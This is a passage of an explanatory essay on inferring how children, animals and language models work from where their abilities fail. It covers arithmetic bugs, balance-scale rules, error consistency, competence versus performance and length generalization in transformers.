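# Inferring a model's mechanism from where its abilities break down

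## What can a model's failures say about how it works?

A language model is a program that has learned, from large amounts of text, to predict how a text continues. It can add numbers, solve word problems and follow instructions, using procedures it learned in training that nobody wrote. It may get its right answers by following a general rule, by recalling examples from its training, or by combining rough tricks that happen to work on familiar inputs. One way to tell these apart is to find where the ability breaks down and study the errors there. Psychologists used this method on children and animals before language models existed, and their cases show both how the reasoning works and how it can go wrong.

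### Errors in children's arithmetic

Some children who are learning subtraction say that 52 − 37 is 25 instead of 15. They take the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so in the units they take 2 from 7, even though the 7 is at the bottom. The same children will say that 64 − 28 is 44 instead of 36. They will get 58 − 23 right, because the upper digit is larger in both columns. A teacher who sets only problems like 58 − 23 cannot tell them from children who understand borrowing.

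The child's mechanism is the procedure the child uses to get from a problem to an answer. The failure boundary is where the answers stop being correct, which here is between problems that need no borrowing and problems that do.

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, called a faulty version of a procedure a bug. Diagnosing a child with a bug meant predicting which problems the child would get wrong and the digits of each wrong answer. They accepted a bug only if it accounted for a whole test. A single wrong answer is weak evidence of a bug, since children also make slips, in which they do something they didn't intend. Brown's group wrote programs to search for bugs (Brown and Richard Burton published on the first, BUGGY, in 1978) and ran them on the work of thousands of pupils. Nearly all the systematic errors came from small changes to the correct procedure.

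Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his errors were random, as the researchers did at first. He added 2975 and 1828 and got 3191 instead of 4803. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. From right to left, the columns came to 13, 9, 17 and 3, so he wrote 1, 9, 1 and 3. The sum came from a word problem he had understood, but the teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same mistake in multiplication, where for 8 × 6 he wrote the 4 of 48 and dropped the 8.

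In Brown and VanLehn's theory of where bugs originate, a child who is missing part of a procedure follows the rest of it until a step becomes impossible, and then improvises. In 407 − 208, for example, the units column needs a borrow, but the digit to borrow from is 0. A child who has never learned what to do here might leave the 0 unchanged and carry on, which gives 209. Another might skip the 0 and borrow from the 4, which gives 109. The correct answer is 199. The children lack the same piece of knowledge but make different errors. Errors past the point where an ability breaks down may therefore reflect improvisation more than the procedure that worked up to that point.

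The method also doesn't always find an explanation. According to *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992), programs for diagnosing subtraction errors could not diagnose about half of the children. Those children may have been making careless slips, switching between methods, or following a rule that no programmer had thought of, and a failed diagnosis does not show which.

### Siegler's balance-scale rules

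From 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler used a more deliberate version of the same reasoning. He designed problems on which a few candidate rules would give different answers. The task was to predict which way a balance scale would tip with weights at various distances on either side. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007) describe the four rules in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*. A child using Rule I compares only the number of weights. With Rule II, the child also compares distances, but only when the weights are equal. With Rule III, the child always considers both, and guesses when they point in opposite directions. With Rule IV, the correct rule, the child multiplies weight by distance on each side and compares the products.

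| Problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, same distances | right | right | right | right |
| Only the weights differ | right | right | right | right |
| Only the distances differ | wrong | right | right | right |
| Cues conflict, side with more weights falls | right | right | guess | right |
| Cues conflict, side with greater distance falls | wrong | wrong | guess | right |
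| Cues conflict, scale balances | wrong | wrong | guess | right |

A child on Rule I gets the problems in the fourth row right without knowing that distance matters, while a child on Rule III knows that it does but scores lower. Ranking the two by their scores on these problems would put the child who understands less first.

Later studies found rules that were missing from Siegler's list. Some children add weight and distance when they should multiply them. If one side has three weights at distance 2 and the other has two weights at distance 4, adding gives 5 and 6 while multiplying gives 6 and 8, so both methods pick the second side. If one side has five weights at distance 1 and the other has two at distance 3, the sums are 6 and 5 but the products are 5 and 6, so a child who adds wrongly picks the first side. Without problems of this second type, a researcher would conclude that the child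 was using the correct rule. Jansen and colleagues also doubt that Rule III is a proper rule, because the behavior associated with it is so irregular.

A more basic objection is that the children may not be using rules. *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) describes a small neural network, a program made of simple connected units whose connection strengths change a little at a time. The network contains no explicit rules, yet it moves from Rule I answers to Rule II answers much as children do. Schapiro and McClelland also point out that children are more likely to answer by a more advanced rule when the two sides differ more in turning force. This difference should affect a system that weighs the cues by degrees, but there is no reason for it to affect a child who applies one of Siegler's rules. Defenders of the rules reply that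 the effect appears only when the difference is extreme. Either way, the pattern of right and wrong answers in the table fits both accounts, so a finer pattern is needed to tell them apart.

### Testing for success and testing for signatures

Researchers who study animal minds meet the same difficulty, usually with less data. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call it a many-to-one mapping problem, because several different cognitive processes can produce the same behavior. They distinguish success testing, which checks whether the animal or machine solves the problem, from signature testing, which looks for errors, biases and limits in how it handles information. A signature here is a specific pattern of this sort that is expected from one mechanism but not from its rivals. It is stronger evidence for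 that mechanism when the rivals are less likely to produce the same pattern.

An earlier experiment from Taylor's group illustrates this. New Caledonian crows that have learned to push down a platform to release food sometimes start dropping stones onto it without training. This apparent insight might come from understanding that the platform needs force, or the crows might only have learned that something has to touch it. In *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?*, Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016) gave twelve crows a choice of 15-gram blocks, which worked the platform, and 1-gram blocks, which did not. A crow that understood force should prefer the heavy blocks. Only two birds dropped blocks spontaneously. One dropped a single light block and stopped; the other dropped 22 light blocks and 12 heavy ones.

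On its own, this could mean that the crows cannot feel the difference, or cannot resist picking up a light block. So the researchers took the birds that had not completed the task, trained them to drop stones, and offered the choice again. This time the crows chose the heavy block first in 125 of 140 trials. Crows can evidently tell the blocks apart and act on the difference, so the earlier indifference to weight is hard to reconcile with an understanding of force. Still, the finding about spontaneous dropping is based on two birds, with nearly all of the evidence coming from one.

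Some animals use what AI researchers would call a shortcut, a procedure that gives right answers on familiar inputs without following the task's general rule. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) reviews experiments in which an animal chooses between samples from two mixed collections of good and bad items. Great apes and kea, a New Zealand parrot, compare the proportions. Capuchin monkeys seem just to avoid the collection with more bad items. If one jar holds 20 good and 5 bad items and the other holds 5 good and 20 bad, both methods lead to the first jar. If the first jar holds 100 good and 20 bad items and the second holds 5 good and 10 bad, the first still offers a better chance of a good item, but a capuchin using its shortcut would choose the second.

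Failures can also mislead researchers about what a system can do. Bastos and Taylor describe a task in which apes had to get food out of a tube with a stick while avoiding a trap. The apes did much better once the apparatus let them pull the food towards themselves and not just push it away. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system's mechanism could do, from performance, what it does in a given test. A researcher who took the apes' poor results with the pushing version as a lack of competence would have been wrong. Similarly, a language model that misreads a question or runs out of room for its answer may fail at a task its mechanism could do.

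In *Old ideas, new twist*, Razavi questions how much of an advance signature testing is, arguing that some of the better animal studies already used it to narrow down the possible mechanisms. Razavi also doubts that it can overcome the stronger version of the many-to-one problem. That doubt seems fair, because two mechanisms that agree on every input have no signature to tell them apart, and however many tests a researcher runs, a rival that nobody has thought of may also fit all the results. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) raises a similar objection to judging AI systems by their outputs, and proposes comparing internal processes as well as behavior. This is at least possible with a language model, since researchers can stop it at any step and read every number inside.

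### What is inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens' lists to each token's list, in amounts that depend on what the lists contain. Another step then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

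Training adjusts the numbers, often billions of them, that govern these steps so that the model gets better at predicting its training text. The training distribution is the range of inputs in that text and how common each kind is. An input is in-distribution if it resembles those in training and out-of-distribution if it differs from them in a known way. Two-digit sums are common on the internet and thirty-digit sums are rare, so the training text may well include the answer to 27 + 36 but almost certainly not the answer to a particular thirty-digit sum. Outsiders often do not know what a commercial model's training text contained, which makes it hard to tell whether an input is in-distribution.

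Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that carries out a particular behavior. To find one, they remove a component's activity (ablation) or replace it with activity from another input (patching), then see how the output changes. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A researcher runs it on "The capital of Poland is", copies the activity of one component, and inserts it into the run about France. If the model now answers "Warsaw", that component was carrying information about the country.

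### Where researchers look for the boundary

Researchers have four main ways of finding where a language model's ability breaks down. The first is to lengthen the input, for example by giving twenty-digit numbers to a model that learned addition from numbers of up to ten digits. Answering correctly on inputs longer than any in training is called length generalization. The second is to change one of the task's usual rules, which produces a counterfactual task variant. In base 9, for instance, 27 + 36 is 64, and a model that answers 63 has added in base 10. The third is to make a perturbation, an edit that should leave either the correct answer or the way to reach it unchanged, such as renaming the shopper in a word problem or adding a remark about the color of her bag. The fourth is to test new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model that has learned to carry out "walk", "jump"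 and "walk twice" is given "jump twice" for the first time. A compositional split divides the data so that such combinations don't appear in training.

Knowing the mechanism, and not just the score, matters because no test can cover every input a model will meet. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, so a test of a thousand sums, or even a million, samples almost none of them. If the model adds column by column and carries correctly, a modest sample is good evidence about the rest. But a model that relies on a shortcut could get the same score if the sample contains no sum on which the shortcut fails. A correct diagnosis lets us predict answers we haven't tested. For example, someone who had worked out the rule followed by the boy who wrote down the wrong digit, using a page of his earlier additions, could have predicted his answer to 2975 + 1828.

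## When does a failure tell two mechanisms apart?

A wrong answer favors one mechanism over another if a system using the first would give that answer more often than a system using the second. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer | mechanism A) / P(answer | mechanism B)

Here P(answer | mechanism A) is the probability that a system using mechanism A would give that particular answer. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

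Suppose that a child with a subtraction bug, who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, answers 25 to 52 − 37 with probability 0.9, and that a child who can borrow but makes random slips gives that answer with probability 0.02. The answer is then 45 times as likely from the bug as from slips. If the child makes the corresponding error on two more problems, the three errors together multiply the odds of the bug over slips by 45³, or about 91,000. A teacher who had thought the bug a thousand times less likely than slips should now think it about 91 times more likely. This calculation assumes that slips on different problems are independent. If the child had copied all three answers from a neighbor, the second and third errors would add very little evidence.

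Suppose the teacher notes only that the child's score fell when the class reached borrowing. The bug would cause a fall, but so could slips, because borrowing adds steps where a child can slip. If a fall of that size has probability 0.6 with the bug and 0.4 with slips, the ratio is only 1.5. It would take about 28 independent falls like this to match the three exact answers as evidence.

Language models' wrong answers can separate explanations in the same way. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026), models saw examples of what a hidden program did and had to predict its output. A poor score could mean that the models settle for overly simple rules or that they copy from the examples. Of the wrong answers, 41% exactly repeated an example's output (70% when the models saw eight examples), and only 2.8% matched the output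 of the simplest program that fit the examples. Copying therefore explains many more of these errors than overly simple rules do, but more than half fit neither explanation.

A likelihood ratio compares only mechanisms somebody has thought of. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used a language model to search for others. They studied errors on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong grid a person drew, the language model proposed small edits to a program for the correct rule. The researchers kept an edited program only if it produced exactly that wrong grid. One such program picks the rightmost object instead of the least common one, a rule that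 fits the first two examples in its puzzle but not the third.

The programs explained 49% of the human errors in the study, and at least half of those explained errors fit two or more programs. When two programs produce the same wrong grid, the likelihood ratio between them on that grid is 1, so a researcher needs another grid where their outputs differ to choose between them. In 1.7% of the explained errors, the program fit every example the person had seen. These people may have reasoned soundly to a rule that the puzzle's designer did not have in mind.

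LeGris and colleagues also found that the programs behind human errors were shorter than the correct ones, by 19% on the puzzles with hand-written solutions. This alone is weak evidence that people simplify, because the editing method tends to shorten programs anyway. The better evidence is the comparison with correct answers, where the same method shortened programs by only 5%.

### Mechanisms that always give the same answers

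Failures can't tell some mechanisms apart. Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses a computer that turns the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It seems to repeat its input, until someone enters 6 and gets 126. The formula (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n fits all six answers, since the product is zero for the first five inputs and 120 for the sixth. The test at 6 therefore rules out repeating in favor of the formula. But the computer might finish by adding 2n and then subtracting n, instead of just adding n. Both methods give the same result for every input, so every answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and no number of tests will change the odds between them.

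The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a system can be described. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computational level is about what problem the system solves, the algorithmic level about the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level about the physical machinery. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, meaning that they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) places weak equivalence at Marr's computational level and strong equivalence at the algorithmic level. Answers alone can establish at most weak equivalence, and researchers have found equally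 accurate networks with different circuits.

The philosopher Owen Flanagan argued that both descriptions of the computer should count as explanations of what it does. Buller objects that they are incompatible claims about the states it passes through. Someone who only wants to predict the output can accept both descriptions, as long as the machine has enough resources. Now suppose it cannot hold a number above 130. For the input 6, adding 6 to 120 gives 126 as before, but adding 12 gives 132, so the longer procedure breaks down. Two procedures that would always agree with unlimited resources can fail on different inputs when resources run out, so these failures can be good evidence about which algorithm the machine uses.

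Psychologists have also used reaction times to tell mechanisms apart. Buller describes a 1966 experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed people lists of one to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been on the list. A person who searched memory and stopped at a match would give the same answers as one who always went through the whole list. Reaction times grew with the length of the list but did not depend on the digit's position in it, so people seemed to search to the end even after finding a match. Buller takes this as a warning against assuming that a mind uses the more efficient of two procedures.

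The textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* lists this kind of timing evidence alongside errors and evidence about intermediate states. Timing is less useful for a transformer, which sends every token through the same number of layers no matter how hard the problem is.

Researchers who compare a model with people cannot establish even weak equivalence, because the model and people would have to agree on every possible input. Richardson and colleagues discuss Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts choices in new experiments better than models designed for those experiments. It often still does so when researchers remove the instructions or replace them with misleading ones. A person who had understood the instructions would change their choices, so Centaur probably relies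 on other regularities in the data.

### Do two systems fail on the same items?

Researchers often want to compare two systems without having a candidate mechanism for either. Accuracy is a poor guide, since two systems can both score 80% and fail on entirely different items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of whether they fail on the same ones, which they call error consistency:

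κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree by chance, which for accuracies p₁ and p₂ is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For two systems that are each 80% accurate, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they agree on 90% of items, κ is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items.

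Geirhos and colleagues used κ to compare people with convolutional neural networks, a type of network for recognizing images. Some images had conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. On these images, κ averaged 0.331 between two people and was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network modeled on the brain's visual system, had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so its errors were much more like the standard network's than like people's.

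Values for later models are higher. *LAION-C* (2025) reports a κ of 0.15 to 0.45 between various vision models and people. The size of the remaining gap depends on how well people agree with each other. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which used a different task, reports an average κ of 0.489 between two people, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, two systems with the same strategy must make consistent errors, but consistent errors do not prove that the strategy is the same. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, sort a list by different steps but always give the same output. However, a shared strategy does not always produce consistent errors, since two children who both know how to borrow but slip at random would have a κ near 0.

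Unequal accuracy also lowers κ, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If one system is 95% accurate and the other 60%, κ cannot exceed about 0.15, even if the better system fails only where the worse one does. If one system is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other does. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per system, at an accuracy of around 75%. When they reanalyzed earlier results, the gap between people and vision models remained, but many of the differences between models could have been noise.

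A κ well above 0 can mislead too, because it may reflect only that some items are hard for everyone. Suppose two systems always get the easy half of a test right, and each gets 60% of the hard half right, independently of the other. Both are 80% accurate overall. They agree on 76% of items, which gives a κ of 0.25, but they may have nothing in common except difficulty with the same kind of item, such as blurred pictures.

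Error consistency also ignores what the wrong answers are. If one child says that 52 − 37 is 25 and another says it is 16, both are counted as wrong, although only 25 is the answer the subtraction bug produces. Klein and colleagues mention a variant for language models, by Goel and others, that compares the answers themselves. This variant seems better for telling mechanisms apart when there are many possible wrong answers.

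### Failures that come from the test

All these comparisons depend on assumptions about the conditions of the test. A child who can borrow should get 52 − 37 right, but only if the child can read the digits and has time to finish. A failure therefore shows that the proposed mechanism or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, and a defender of the mechanism can blame the assumptions.

Suppose a model that has learned a rule still fails a test half the time because the answer format is unfamiliar, while a model without the rule fails 95% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the rule is missing by only 1.9. If researchers change the format so that a model with the rule fails 5% of the time, and a model without it still fails 95% of the time, a failure multiplies those odds by 19.

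Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that AI researchers have neglected this problem, which psychologists have dealt with for decades. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. This suggests that they expect things to fall but have poor control of their hands. In the linguist Noam Chomsky's terms, they have the competence but their performance doesn't show it. Firestone recommends putting human limits on machines, putting machine limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

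Some image networks, for example, confidently label patterns of visual noise as a crossword puzzle or an armadillo. This may reflect the task rather than a profound difference from human vision, because the networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels, none of which is "noise". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, people picked the network's label more often than they would have by chance.

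A comparison of language models with people on nested grammar had a similar flaw. In "The keys that the man near the windows holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the two nouns in between. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people were better than language models at difficult sentences of this kind. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, recount that Andrew Lampinen noticed the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received the sentences with no explanation. When he added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

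The examples may have taught the models something about these sentences, not just shown them what the task was. But the people's training may have done the same for them, so the original result is poor evidence that people have a grammatical ability the models lack.

Millière and Rathkopf describe several other ways a model can fail at something it is able to do. One is that the question may demand an extra skill. Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences, which often showed a better grasp of grammar than the models' explicit answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether a model can follow someone's false belief, where a model that cannot answer in the required format may still give the right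 ending a higher probability.

A model may also fail because it can't do enough computation before it answers. Many models do much better when they write out intermediate steps first, although their weights are the same. One mechanism can also interfere with another. In small transformers trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, a circuit for the general rule formed while the network was still getting new sums wrong. Memorized answers interfered with the circuit, and performance improved once further training removed them. Someone who judged the network by its answers before then would have concluded that it had not learned the rule.

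Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers apply the distinction unfairly. Researchers readily suspect that a model has succeeded without the underlying competence, but seldom ask whether it has failed despite having it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises a related worry that linguists overlook slips of the tongue in people but expect near-perfect scores from a model before crediting it with the same competence. The complaint seems right about comparisons with people. It matters less for predicting where a particular model will fail, because a limit on performance will make the model fail even if it has the competence.

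### When is a performance limit a real explanation?

If researchers could attribute any failure to some limit, no failure would be evidence of a missing ability. So a proposed limit needs to have other consequences that they can check.

Language models have often miscounted the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares this to a limit of perception, since a model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. If that is the cause, a model should count correctly when someone types the word with spaces between the letters, so that each letter is its own token. If it still miscounts, the tokens are not the whole problem. This kind of test is informative only if the change doesn't do the task for the model. A calculator would fix almost any failure at addition, but a model's success with one would not show that it could add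 all along.

A proposed limit is easier to test if it makes quantitative predictions. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes many errors to imprecise attention. When a task involves many similar tokens, the model fails to pick out the right ones exactly. The paper derives a formula for the error rate from this idea, and error rates that departed from the formula would have counted against the account. The formula matched the observed rates in several tasks, including some where the prompt spelled out the algorithm, so the errors there probably didn't come from not knowing the procedure. The paper also found some signs that models use inconsistent algorithms for tasks such as arithmetic, so imprecise attention may not explain every error in those tasks.

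In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) say in advance what competence would require. They give a model shuffled statements about a line of people, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and ask about the people at the two ends. A second version of each problem rewords some of the statements, for example as "Bob is behind Amy". A competent model should get both versions right however long the line is. With 1,024 people, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original problems right, but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs.

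They also varied how much GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering. On lines of up to 1,024 people, its accuracy on the original wording was 77.1% with no reasoning and 99.9% at the highest setting. The model was the same, so most of the failures without reasoning came from too little computation, not from an inability to apply the rule. (Whether this also explains failures on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi is disputed.) With 2,048 people, accuracy at the highest setting was still 94% on the original wording but only 65% on the reworded version. The test at that length also presented the statements differently, so the lower accuracy may not be due to length.

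Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that the cause of such failures can't be determined from the failures alone. The successes also don't show that a model worked its way along the line. For example, if Amy is at the front, the only statement about her puts her in front of somebody, and a model could answer the question from that statement alone.

Sometimes a missing ability is the only plausible explanation left for a model's failure. Firestone discusses an experiment by Kim and colleagues, who trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. All nine performed at or near chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned almost nothing from a million. Human limits could not explain the gap, since people did better. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the drawings were not obviously suited to people.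 Even ducklings can manage similar tasks. Firestone concludes that the networks lacked the ability, but allows that an even more accommodating test might show otherwise.

Millière and Rathkopf suggest deciding such cases by where in the system the failure starts. A failure counts against the system's competence if it starts in the parts that explain its successes at the task. If it starts somewhere else, it is a limit on performance. By this standard, the memorized answers that interfered with the small transformer's addition were a limit on performance, because the circuit for the general rule was intact. Applying the standard requires knowing which parts of the model do what, and nobody can learn that from the model's answers alone.

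## Why do models that handle short inputs fail on long ones?

In a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, transformers trained to add numbers of up to 15 digits did well on them but failed on numbers of 20 digits. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) recounts this result, which held for models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). After training on 30-digit numbers, however, models could generalize to 60 digits. Addition follows the same rule at every length, so the failure at 20 digits may be due more to the training than to a limit on what such models can learn.

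A model may fail on long inputs because it relies on a shortcut, but it may also lack trained encodings for late positions, spread its attention too thinly, or make small errors that add up.

### Shortcuts, position codes and thin attention

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of a's. If no training string has more than 50 a's, a model could count the a's and check the total against a stored list of the even numbers up to 50. It would be right on every training string but wrong on a string with 52 a's. It would still be right on a string of 500 letters if only 20 of them were a's. Testing the model on long strings with few a's would therefore help a researcher tell this shortcut from a general difficulty with length.

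Position codes can make a model fail on long inputs even if its procedure is general. Attention by itself carries little information about token order, so many transformers add a position code, a learned list of numbers, for each position. If no training input is longer than 50 tokens, training never adjusts the code for position 51, which keeps its arbitrary starting values. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, avoided this by starting each training input at a random position. A 20-token input might occupy positions 1 to 20 or positions 93 to 112, so all 150 codes were trained although no input was longer than 50 tokens. If a model was trained without this precaution, a researcher can move a short input to late positions. If the model fails on it there, the input's length is not the cause.

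Attention can also become too diffuse. Each earlier token gets a score, and its share of the attention depends on how that score compares with the others. If the relevant token scores s points more than each of the other n − 1 tokens, its share is:

share = eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

If the relevant token's score is higher than every other token's by s = 5, it gets 94% of the attention among 10 tokens, 60% among 100 and 13% among 1,000. At 1,000 tokens, it still gets more attention than any other token, but the model retrieves mostly a mixture of the wrong ones. Huang and colleagues' theory removes this problem by multiplying all scores by the logarithm of the input length n, which turns eˢ into nˢ. Even with s = 2, the relevant token's share then rises from 92% among 10 tokens to 99% among 100. If sharpening a model's attention this way restored its accuracy on long inputs, the failure was probably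 caused by attention spread too thinly.

### How small errors add up

A procedure can be correct and still fail on long inputs if its steps are not perfectly reliable. If each step goes wrong with probability h, independently of the others, the probability of completing K steps without an error is (1 − h)ᴷ. With 99.9% accuracy per step, a run of 1,000 steps has no errors about 37% of the time.

| Steps | 99% accurate per step | 99.9% accurate per step | 99.99% accurate per step |
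|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

This kind of decline is steady enough to predict. A model with a constant error rate that solves 95% of 50-step problems should solve about 90% of 100-step problems and 86% of 150-step problems. If it solves 95% at 50 steps and 5% at 51, something other than a constant error rate is responsible. Untrained position codes would cause a drop at exactly that point. Many graphs space lengths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally, which makes even the steady decline in the middle column of the table look like a cliff. Plotting the logarithm of accuracy against length on a linear scale avoids this, since a constant error rate then gives a straight line.

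A system that follows the right procedure with 99.99% accuracy per step still fails about one in ten 1,000-step problems. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) argues that for a rule without exceptions, such as addition, any accuracy below 100% proves that a model has not learned the rule at all. By that standard, this system has learned nothing of the rule. Wei's argument is that a child who understands addition "does not occasionally calculate 2+2=5", but children who understand arithmetic do make slips, especially in long calculations.

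Wei's own theory also gives a reason to doubt the claim. One of its conditions for generalization is stability, meaning that a system must correct small disturbances before they build up, as they do in a game of telephone. Wei built a network that learns a local rule in training and, when it runs, rounds every value to a definite symbol after each step. With only 99 parameters, it learned binary addition from 16-bit numbers and then added million-bit numbers correctly. Without the rounding, the network would contain the same learned rule but small errors could accumulate. So the experiment shows that a network can generalize perfectly, but not that a network with occasional errors lacks the rule. (It also had an easier task than most transformers, since Wei trained it directly on the individual steps.)

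*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) describes a model that could still apply its rule on inputs where it was failing. The paper studied looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation on longer inputs. The task was to start at one item in a network of facts and follow a chain of relations, like finding the home city of someone's mother's employer. Training inputs had at most 12 tokens. On 30-token inputs, one model got only 5.5% of steps 12 through 19 right. When the researchers replaced the internal state that held the model's current place in the chain with the state from the same point in a 20-token version of the input, accuracy on the next step rose to 83.6%. The model could evidently still carry out the step, but the state it was working from had deteriorated.

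Because of this deterioration, the error rate need not stay constant. Liang and colleagues write the probability of a flawless run as:

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₖ)

Here each h is the probability of an error at that step if all the earlier steps were right. Suppose h starts near zero and grows by 0.001 percentage points per step. The model would then complete 95% of 100-step runs but fewer than 1% of 1,000-step runs. With a constant error rate and the same success rate at 100 steps, the fall would be much smaller. A sharp drop is therefore evidence against a constant error rate, but it doesn't rule out accumulating errors.

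Errors can also cause further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models err more often when their input contains their own earlier mistakes, an effect called self-conditioning. The paper also examines failed runs by AI agents for signs of this effect, such as misjudging progress because of an earlier output. It estimates that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for AI assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures are rough because whether an agent's step was correct is often a matter of judgment.

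Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, can't lower the probability of a flawless run, because that depends only on what happens before the first error. When researchers score each step separately, it appears as a drop in accuracy over the run, even though the steps get no harder. Researchers can test for it by replacing the model's earlier mistakes with correct steps. If accuracy recovers, the mistakes caused the drop, not the length of the text.

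### Tasks with a program that works at every length

Even when researchers have trained all the position codes, transformers handle long inputs well on some tasks and badly on others. The best current explanation starts from RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. RASP-L is a version of RASP that restricts how a program can use positions. In 2024 Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture, that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a simple RASP-L program can solve. The idea is that training favors simple solutions. If one short program works at every length, it may also be the simplest way to fit the short inputs. Otherwise, the simplest fit may work only up to the training length.

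The conjecture had experimental support but no proof, and RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so it was hard to show that a task could not be expressed in it. Huang and colleagues supplied a proof and a formal definition for a related language, C-RASP, where the C stands for counting. At each position, a C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition. It can add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". In the extended version they used, it can also look back a fixed distance or check, for example, whether a position is even.

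For example, a program can check whether a string contains an a followed directly by a b by marking every b that directly follows an a, counting the marks, and answering yes if there is at least one. Another can check whether brackets balance by testing that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the two totals are equal at the end. Both programs work for strings of any length.

Huang and colleagues' theorem is about an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner considers transformers that can read n tokens and give the right answer on every input of up to n/2 tokens. It picks one that is close to the simplest, by a measure that includes the number of layers, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. The measure also penalizes attention between distant positions that depends only on where they are. Huang and colleagues prove that if a C-RASP program solves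 the task, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer will be right on all inputs of up to n tokens, including those twice as long as any it was fitted to.

The proof works by elimination. A limit on complexity leaves the learner finitely many procedures to choose from. Each wrong procedure gives a wrong answer at some length, and the learner can't choose it once n/2 reaches that length. When n is large enough, only procedures that are right at every length remain.

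A real transformer has no such guarantee, because it is trained on a small sample of the possible inputs and training may not find a solution close to the simplest. The theorem also doesn't specify how large n has to be. For a task outside C-RASP, it doesn't rule out success at twice the training length, so experiments are needed to find out whether transformers fail on such tasks.

### Parity and copying

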